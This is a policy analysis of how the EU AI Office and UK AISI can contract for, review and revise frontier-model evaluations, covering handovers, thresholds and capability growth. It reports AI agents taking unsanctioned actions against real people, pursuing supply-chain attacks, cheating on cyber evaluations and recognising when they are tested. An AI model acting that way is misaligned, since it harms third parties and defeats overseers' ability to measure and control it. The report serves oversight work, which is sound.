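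Two governments can share the cost of an assessment. The AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models. A joint assessment lets each team question the other's methods, but separate assessments would be better at exposing a mistake the teams might agree on when working together. A second assessment could nearly double the cost, so the AI Office should probably reserve it for results close to a threshold or cases where it expects a company to sue.

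All of these checks require the files. Keeping the Commission's new tests private doesn't ensure that officials can run them, so the contract should also require the contractor to deliver the marking guides, the code, the prompts for both the model and the automated grader, the tool settings, and the full record of every answer, including failed runs. A summary score with a few examples isn't enough. Common software also helps. For instance, a government that already uses Inspect can run a test built in Inspect without first learning the supplier's own system.

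Full ownership may be too much to ask for a test that already exists. SecureBio, for instance, would have good reason to refuse to sell the rights to its Virology Capabilities Test, or to charge heavily for them. A permanent licence to run the test, change it and pass it to another contractor would cover most of what officials need, though they would still have to find out who else can use the questions.

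Knowledge that exists only in people's heads is harder to secure. British reviewers of a draft of the IAEA's 2013 guide pointed out that competence often lies with individuals rather than organisations. They proposed that a contract should not bind the buyer to a supplier after the competent people have left, and the IAEA accepted the point (IAEA, 2011). Under one of its own contracts, ONR can approve or refuse replacements for a supplier's key staff, although it may not refuse unreasonably. An AI contract could name the two or three people whose departure would matter most and let the government end the work early if the supplier can't replace them.

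Officials should find out early whether a handover will work. A few months before the contract ends, they could give the files to someone who had no part in writing the test and ask that person to reproduce an old result. The original team would still be there to answer questions, and each question would show what is missing from the instructions. The government could hold back part of the final payment until the exercise succeeds.

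### SaferAI's review of AISI

Government assessors make mistakes too, and the IAEA recommends regular audits and independent peer reviews of regulators, with the results made public. During a routine cyber evaluation, the AI Security Institute found that its AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this failure itself, and an outside reviewer could check whether it had missed others.

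The clearest example of an outside review is the one that DSIT commissioned from SaferAI in October 2025 for £63,543. The award notice, DSIT's *Justification* (2025), lists a lowest offer of £63,542.92 and a highest of £64,000, although SaferAI was the only bidder. SaferAI may have lowered its price slightly, or the larger figure may have been the budget. DSIT attributed the lack of competition to "technical reasons", which it did not describe, and the notice includes neither a deadline nor a list of methods to examine.

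No public report of the result appears to exist, and it is unclear whether AISI changed anything because of it. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, so the contract cost about five months' pay at the top of that range. That could cover a careful reading of AISI's documents and a round of interviews, but probably not many repeated tests.

SaferAI's expertise in risk modelling made it a reasonable choice, but if AISI adopted the methods SaferAI recommended, another reviewer should do the next assessment. Otherwise, SaferAI would be checking its own advice. The same applies to its risk models for the Commission.

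The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, described AISI's work as "world-leading", according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. That praise is useful evidence of AISI's reputation, but officials can't use it to judge whether a particular threshold is in the right place. AISI could make the SaferAI review more useful by publishing a summary with its reply to each recommendation, leaving out sensitive parts if necessary. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the review led to changes or AISI ignored it.

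### Is it quicker and cheaper to buy expertise?

A government that wants results soon has a good argument for spending its money on contractors, because a contractor that already employs a virologist can start work while the government is still recruiting one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Many of AISI's staff turned down pay packages worth millions. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, thinks it needs about $100 million.

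Hiring contractors has not been especially quick, though. The first meeting with Technopolis came nine months after the Commission's tender. Contractors may also lack the national security expertise that the AI Security Institute says state evaluators can draw on.

An in-house team would cost less if it only had to check the contractors' work. ONR's standard doesn't require the buyer to match the contractor's depth of expertise, so the AI Office wouldn't need to reproduce the expertise of all six organisations on the chemical and biological lot. Two specialists for each of the five risk lots might be enough to begin with. If each specialist cost €120,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the ten would cost €1.2 million a year, about 40% of the roughly €3 million a year that the Commission planned to spend on the tender. That is a large addition, but without it officials could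 spend the €3 million on tests that they can't defend in court.

The more serious weakness of in-house expertise is staff turnover. AISI's researchers often come for what some of them call a "tour of duty", and the AI Office's contract staff can stay for six years at most. An official who supervises a biology contract may therefore leave before the contractor does. ONR expects a formal handover when someone with intelligent customer duties moves on, and the AI Office will need the same.

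Governments can also use contracts to build up their own teams. The IAEA lists developing internal skills as a legitimate reason to hire outside experts. The Commission's contractors already hold workshops with officials, and the Office could also require hands-on training over three years. In the first year an official would watch the contractor run a test, in the second they would run it together, and in the third the official would run it alone. This would slow the contractor down and take up officials' time, but the Office would find out before the contract ended whether its staff could manage without help.

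## Revising assessments as models and knowledge change

A contractor that started work for the European Commission in 2026 may still be testing models for it at the end of 2028. By then the models, the tests and experts' understanding of the risk will all have changed. Officials need to know which change they are dealing with, because the remedies differ. A harder test helps when models have become too capable for the old one, but not when a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

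### Four kinds of change

Models sometimes improve faster than their testers expect. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network on which AI agents practise attacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no human defenders.

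Tests can also stop discriminating, which happens when the best models all score so high that the results no longer separate them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A better model could now gain at most 2.4 points. (The September score comes from a revised version of the tier, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

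A set of tests may become too easy in one area and stay useful in another. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that part of the suite can still measure large improvements.

Some models can recognise when they are being tested. On 20 April 2026, AISI described running an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This would not lower a test score by itself, but a model that knows AISI is running it could guess that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

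Experts also revise their view of the risk itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. The test alone could not establish this, because the simulated network had no cloud services or real users. Haigh also drew on what the NCSC knows about how organisations protect themselves.

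One result can involve several of these changes at once. Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so they can be ranked by cost but not by success rate. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An official who looked only at pass or fail would miss this 60% fall in the cost of an attack.

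### What three years of growth does to a fixed threshold

In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI measures length by the time a human expert needs for the task. At that rate, the length would grow about 23-fold over a three-year contract.

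AISI soon revised its estimate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, which AISI calculated in February 2026 from models released since late 2024. That rate gives 7.7 doublings in three years, or about 200-fold growth, nearly nine times as much as under the earlier estimate. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering.

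Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models on 291 cyber tasks and estimated that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, late 2025 | 8 months | 4.5 | 23-fold |
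| Lyptus Research, cyber | 5.7 months | 6.3 | 80-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 7.7 | 200-fold |
| AISI's calculation from METR's software tests | 4.2 months | 8.6 | 380-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time make a large difference after three years. If AISI leaves any one model out of its calculation, the estimated doubling time falls between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over three years, a doubling time of 4.1 months gives about 440-fold growth, while 5.0 months gives about 150-fold.

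The 4.7-month doubling time is the latest AISI has given in months, but it may already be too long. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did considerably better than the trend predicted. AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens. If the doubling time shortened in proportion, it would fall to just under three months, and three years would bring growth of nearly 5,000-fold. AISI has not published that figure and warns that its curve is not a forecast. However, *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reports that AISI revised its forecasts upwards throughout 2026 and that progress was still faster.

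AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed four times out of five on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Suppose officials had set a threshold of eight hours at the time of the release, 30 times as long. Models would reach it in 39 months if the task length doubled every eight months, after a three-year contract had ended, but in 23 months if it doubled every 4.7 months, with the contract still running.

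In practice they took about eight months. In May 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six AISI tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had timed few people on them. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so it could not measure how much longer a task the model might complete.

A threshold fixed at the start of a contract can therefore become useless long before the work ends. Once every new model crosses it, officials can no longer use it to decide which ones need a full investigation. They would do better to fix the amount of harm they are willing to accept and have the contractor recalculate the score that corresponds to it as the evidence changes. The threshold should also specify the token limit, because a model that stays below it at 2.5 million tokens may cross it at 50 million. Danger may grow more slowly than task length,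 because a model that can work 200 times as long does not do 200 times the damage if defenders improve too.

### Contract terms that cope with change

The European Commission's tender notice mentions only on-demand evaluations and regular briefings from this table, but the contracts themselves may include some of the other terms.

| Term | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand tasks | New models and urgent questions | A retainer or higher day rates, because the contractor has to keep specialists free |
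| Regular briefings | Incidents, new elicitation methods and changes in expert opinion | Experts' time, and officials' time to act on what they hear |
| Expiry dates on tests and thresholds | Tests that have become too easy, and outdated risk models | Renewing tests even when nothing important has changed |
| Hidden reserve questions | Leaked questions, and models that have outgrown the main set | Questions that the Commission may never use |
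| Break clauses | A contract that no longer suits the risk | Higher bids, and contractors that hesitate to hire |
| Budget for unforeseen risks | Dangers that the tender did not name | Less money for the risks it did name |

On-demand work can use up a budget quickly. If the contractor on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm kept a third of its planned €600,000 a year for on-demand evaluations and each cost €50,000, it could do four a year. OpenAI alone released at least four notable models in 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Officials would therefore need a cheap screening test to decide which models should get a €50,000 evaluation.

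How soon a threshold should expire depends on how fast the risk changes. At a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in a year. Six months would be a reasonable life for a cyber threshold, while a threshold for a slower-moving risk could last longer. The contract should keep an expired threshold in force provisionally until officials adopt a new one. Otherwise, the Commission would have no threshold if the contractor delivered late.

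Reserve questions that are no harder than the main set can reveal a leak, but models will outgrow both sets at the same time. The contractor should also write some reserve questions that no current model can answer, though this is difficult to do well, as Zero Energy showed. Alternatively, the contractor can regularly rebuild the test from new material. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. Part of that gap may be because the model had learned about the older flaws in training, which is another reason to use recent ones.

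A break clause would let the Commission end a contract or redirect the work. If it could do so every year, a contractor with a €1.8 million award could count on only the first year's €600,000, and a small non-profit might not hire a specialist on that basis. Compensation equal to three months of contract payments would cost €150,000 and make hiring less risky.

A reserve of 10% for unforeseen risks would have taken about €900,000 of the €9.08 million tender, or €300,000 a year. EU procurement law limits how far a buyer can change a contract after signing it, so the tender has to describe the reserve. Officials should also be able to carry unspent money into the next year. If they would lose it instead, they may spend it on whichever project is ready rather than on the risk that most needs attention.

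None of these terms deals directly with models that recognise when they are being tested. The contract could require the contractor to remove clues to its own identity, vary the test environment, and search the model's recorded reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. The contractor could also have to run the same task in two settings, one more realistic than the other. If the model behaved very differently in the two, that would be a reason to distrust the more reassuring result.

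### Dangers that cross lots or fit none

The Commission's five risk lots give each contractor a clear subject, but some recent findings would be hard to assign to a single lot. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A contractor on cyber offence might treat the cheating as a nuisance and remove the affected scores. A contractor on loss of control might never see the same records, though they would be important evidence for its assessment.

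The incident during AISI's own cyber testing raises the same problem. In October the institute examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. Although the test was about hacking skill, AISI treated this as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model acted against its operators' intentions. By then the institute had also run simulations to look for such behaviour, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

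Biological risk can also depend on software skills. Developers of AI tools for biology sometimes limit who may use them. AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published tools from limited information, which would let people get around those limits. A biology contractor that only asked models about viruses would miss this route, and so would a cyber contractor that only tested whether models could break into computers.

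Two moderate risks can also combine into a serious one. Suppose an attacker has to persuade an employee to reveal a password and then break into a control system, with a 10% chance of success at each step. If an AI model raises each chance to 25%, the chance of completing both steps rises from 1% to 6.25%. The contractors assessing manipulation and cyber offence each find a 2.5-fold rise in risk. If each contractor's threshold is a threefold rise, neither reports a serious risk, although the attack is now more than six times as likely to succeed. Five risks make ten pairs, and the tender does not assign any of these pairs to a contractor.

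Other dangers do not clearly fit any of the tender's lots. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Office gave its advisory forum an overview of technological developments that included the automation of AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, every threshold in the tender could go out of date sooner. Automated AI research could fit under loss of control, but its effects would reach well beyond that risk. The sixth lot covers all the risks but does not include a risk model that combines them.

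The AI Office could ask all its contractors to meet twice a year and try to construct an attack from one another's results. It could also keep all test records in one place and let every contractor search them for behaviour relevant to its own risk. Shared descriptions of common steps would help too. Jackson and colleagues point out that cyber security has MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, but that chemical and biological threats, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent.

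Sharing more information is also risky, particularly in biology. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that a risk model's structure was often more useful to outsiders and less sensitive than its numbers. A biology contractor could therefore show the other contractors which steps a scenario involves without revealing how to carry them out.

### When to reassess

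Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model. They generally thought that important new evidence should prompt an update, and that a fixed calendar alone would not be enough. A yearly review could come far too late after a new model, or waste money when little has changed. They also worried the field has too few resources to keep up. Clear triggers help contractors use those resources well, because they can check the part of the assessment that the new evidence affects before redoing all of it.

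The AI Act does not define triggers for revising a contractor's work, so the AI Office would have to write its own. These definitions would be workable:

| Trigger | What counts | First step |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A model or updated version that beats the last one assessed by more than the margin of error on a screening test | Run the full test for each risk where the score rose |
| New elicitation method | A technique or larger budget that clearly raises the score of a model already assessed | Retest the models closest to a threshold |
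| Incident | An event that contradicts an assumption in a risk model or shows a route to harm that it left out | Correct the risk model, then decide whether to retest |
| Qualified alert | A formal warning from the scientific panel | Decide in writing, by a set date, whether to reassess |

The definition of a new model has to include updates to existing ones. After AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the institute received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. That checkpoint was the first to complete both of the cyber ranges AISI had at the time. It solved one of them, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. If officials had waited for a new product name before testing again, they would have missed this result.

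New elicitation methods can matter as much as new models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular found evidence that standard evaluation set-ups may now underestimate what models can do on cyber tasks. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that one recent model could reliably complete rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. No model completed The Last Ones, an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens. But on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. The contractor should therefore find out where the score levels off before it rules out a capability.

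Uuk reported that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response to the incidents of 2026. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The AI Office could ask its own contractors the same questions. An incident may show that a risk model was based on a barrier that did not exist, and the contractor should correct the risk model even if no test score has changed.

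The Commission should have a deadline for responding to an alert from the scientific panel because it is free not to act on one. Otherwise, officials could leave an alert unanswered without ever deciding to reject it.

To use these triggers, the contractor needs the record of assumptions and evidence that Jackson and colleagues recommend. In the grid scenario, for example, the estimate of €15 million a year in expected damage assumed ten attempts a year. Many would-be attackers cannot use the best models freely, because the companies that run them monitor use and block some requests. But they can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July the AI Security Institute estimated that such models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By December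 the NCSC was citing a gap of four to six months.

If a capable open-weight model doubled the number of attempts, the expected damage in the grid scenario would rise to €30 million a year, even if no closed model's test score changed. A contractor that had recorded "ten attempts a year, because few attackers have access" would know at once which number to revisit. Officials should also keep a fixed review date, since a slow change may never trigger a review on its own.

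### Reopening a closed case

A reassessment may concern a company that the Commission has already investigated and cleared. Under Article 6 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, if the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine and then finds no grounds for one, it must close them with a formal decision. If another company's complaint started the case, that company can give its views before the Commission closes it.

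The European Commission may reopen a closed case if the measures it required do not work, if the company breaks a binding commitment, or if the decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It may also do so if the systemic risks that the model poses in the EU change significantly. The word "including" before these grounds suggests that the list is not complete.

The regulation does not define a "significant" change. Suppose the Commission closed a case in January because a model scored 57% on the grid test, below a 60% threshold. In September a better prompting method raises the score to 65%. The company could argue that the model, and therefore the risk, is the same as in January, and that only the testers have improved. The Commission could reply that attackers can now use the method too, so the risk has grown. It might also argue that its January decision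 rested on incomplete information, since the regulation does not limit this ground to information that the company supplied. The Commission could then reopen a case because of a contractor's poor elicitation, even if the company had answered every question honestly.

Even if the risk has changed, the Commission would still have to show an infringement before it could fine the company. It might also be unfair to judge the company's conduct in January by a method from September. If officials mainly want to reduce the danger, a new evaluation under Article 92 may suit them better, because it can lead to required changes without a fine.

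The reopening power covers the model in the original case, so a clearly new model would need its own proceedings. The regulation does not specify when an updated version becomes a different model. The decision to close a case should therefore identify the exact version the Commission examined, the test it used and the token limit. Without that record, neither side could show later what had changed.

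### Keeping results comparable

The AI Office must revise its tests or it will miss new dangers, but if it revises them constantly, nobody will be able to tell whether a rising score means that models have improved or that the test has become easier. Companies also need to know what standard applies to them before they release a product. The regulation's recitals give legal certainty as a reason for its rules on opening and closing proceedings.

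AISI handles part of this conflict by measuring models in two ways. It has kept the 2.5-million-token limit for its trend line so that new results stay comparable with earlier ones, although it knows the limit understates what models can do. It also tests models with much larger token budgets to find out what they can do now. A contractor for the AI Office could do the same. Officials would then use the comparable score to follow the trend and the high-budget score to judge the danger.

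Version control means numbering every test and recording exactly what each version contains. The record should include the token limit, the version of the model under test, and all the files officials need to rerun the test. The Zero Energy results show why this matters. A configuration mistake gave the models more network access than AISI had intended, so they effectively began inside the network. Mathur reported that the next version will isolate the network better and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. A model that fails the new version from the outside could still be more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, which had an easier start.

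During an overlap period, the contractor runs the old and new versions of a test on the same models. Suppose two models score 50% and 70% on the old grid test, and 20% and 36% on a harder replacement. The old threshold of 60% is halfway between the first two scores, so a rough equivalent on the new test would be 28%, halfway between 20% and 36%. In practice the contractor would need more than two models, since a conversion based on only a few could be misleading. AISI found that newer models do worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

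An overlap doubles the testing while it lasts and may delay the new version by months. The contractor could reduce the extra testing and delay by permanently keeping a small set of old questions and running it on every new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar practice for safeguards, in which the company checks new models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) from earlier periods of testing.

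The Commission could give companies reasonable certainty by applying the version of the assessment in force on the day it opens an evaluation, even if a new version comes out before the evaluation ends. Officials would need an exception for urgent dangers, so that they could act on a serious finding from the new version. When they use the exception, they should explain why they could not wait and let the company respond to the new test as well as the old one.

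Each change to a test or threshold should also have a written explanation, dated before the contractor applies the change to any company. It should state what new evidence prompted the change, who approved it, which alternatives they rejected, and whether any earlier finding would have been different. Writing these explanations takes officials' time and gives a company's lawyers more to argue with, but it makes it much harder for officials to move a threshold just to catch or clear a particular model. A company can check a reason such as "a new prompting method raised the scores of three assessed models by eight points on average", but not one such as "technological progress".
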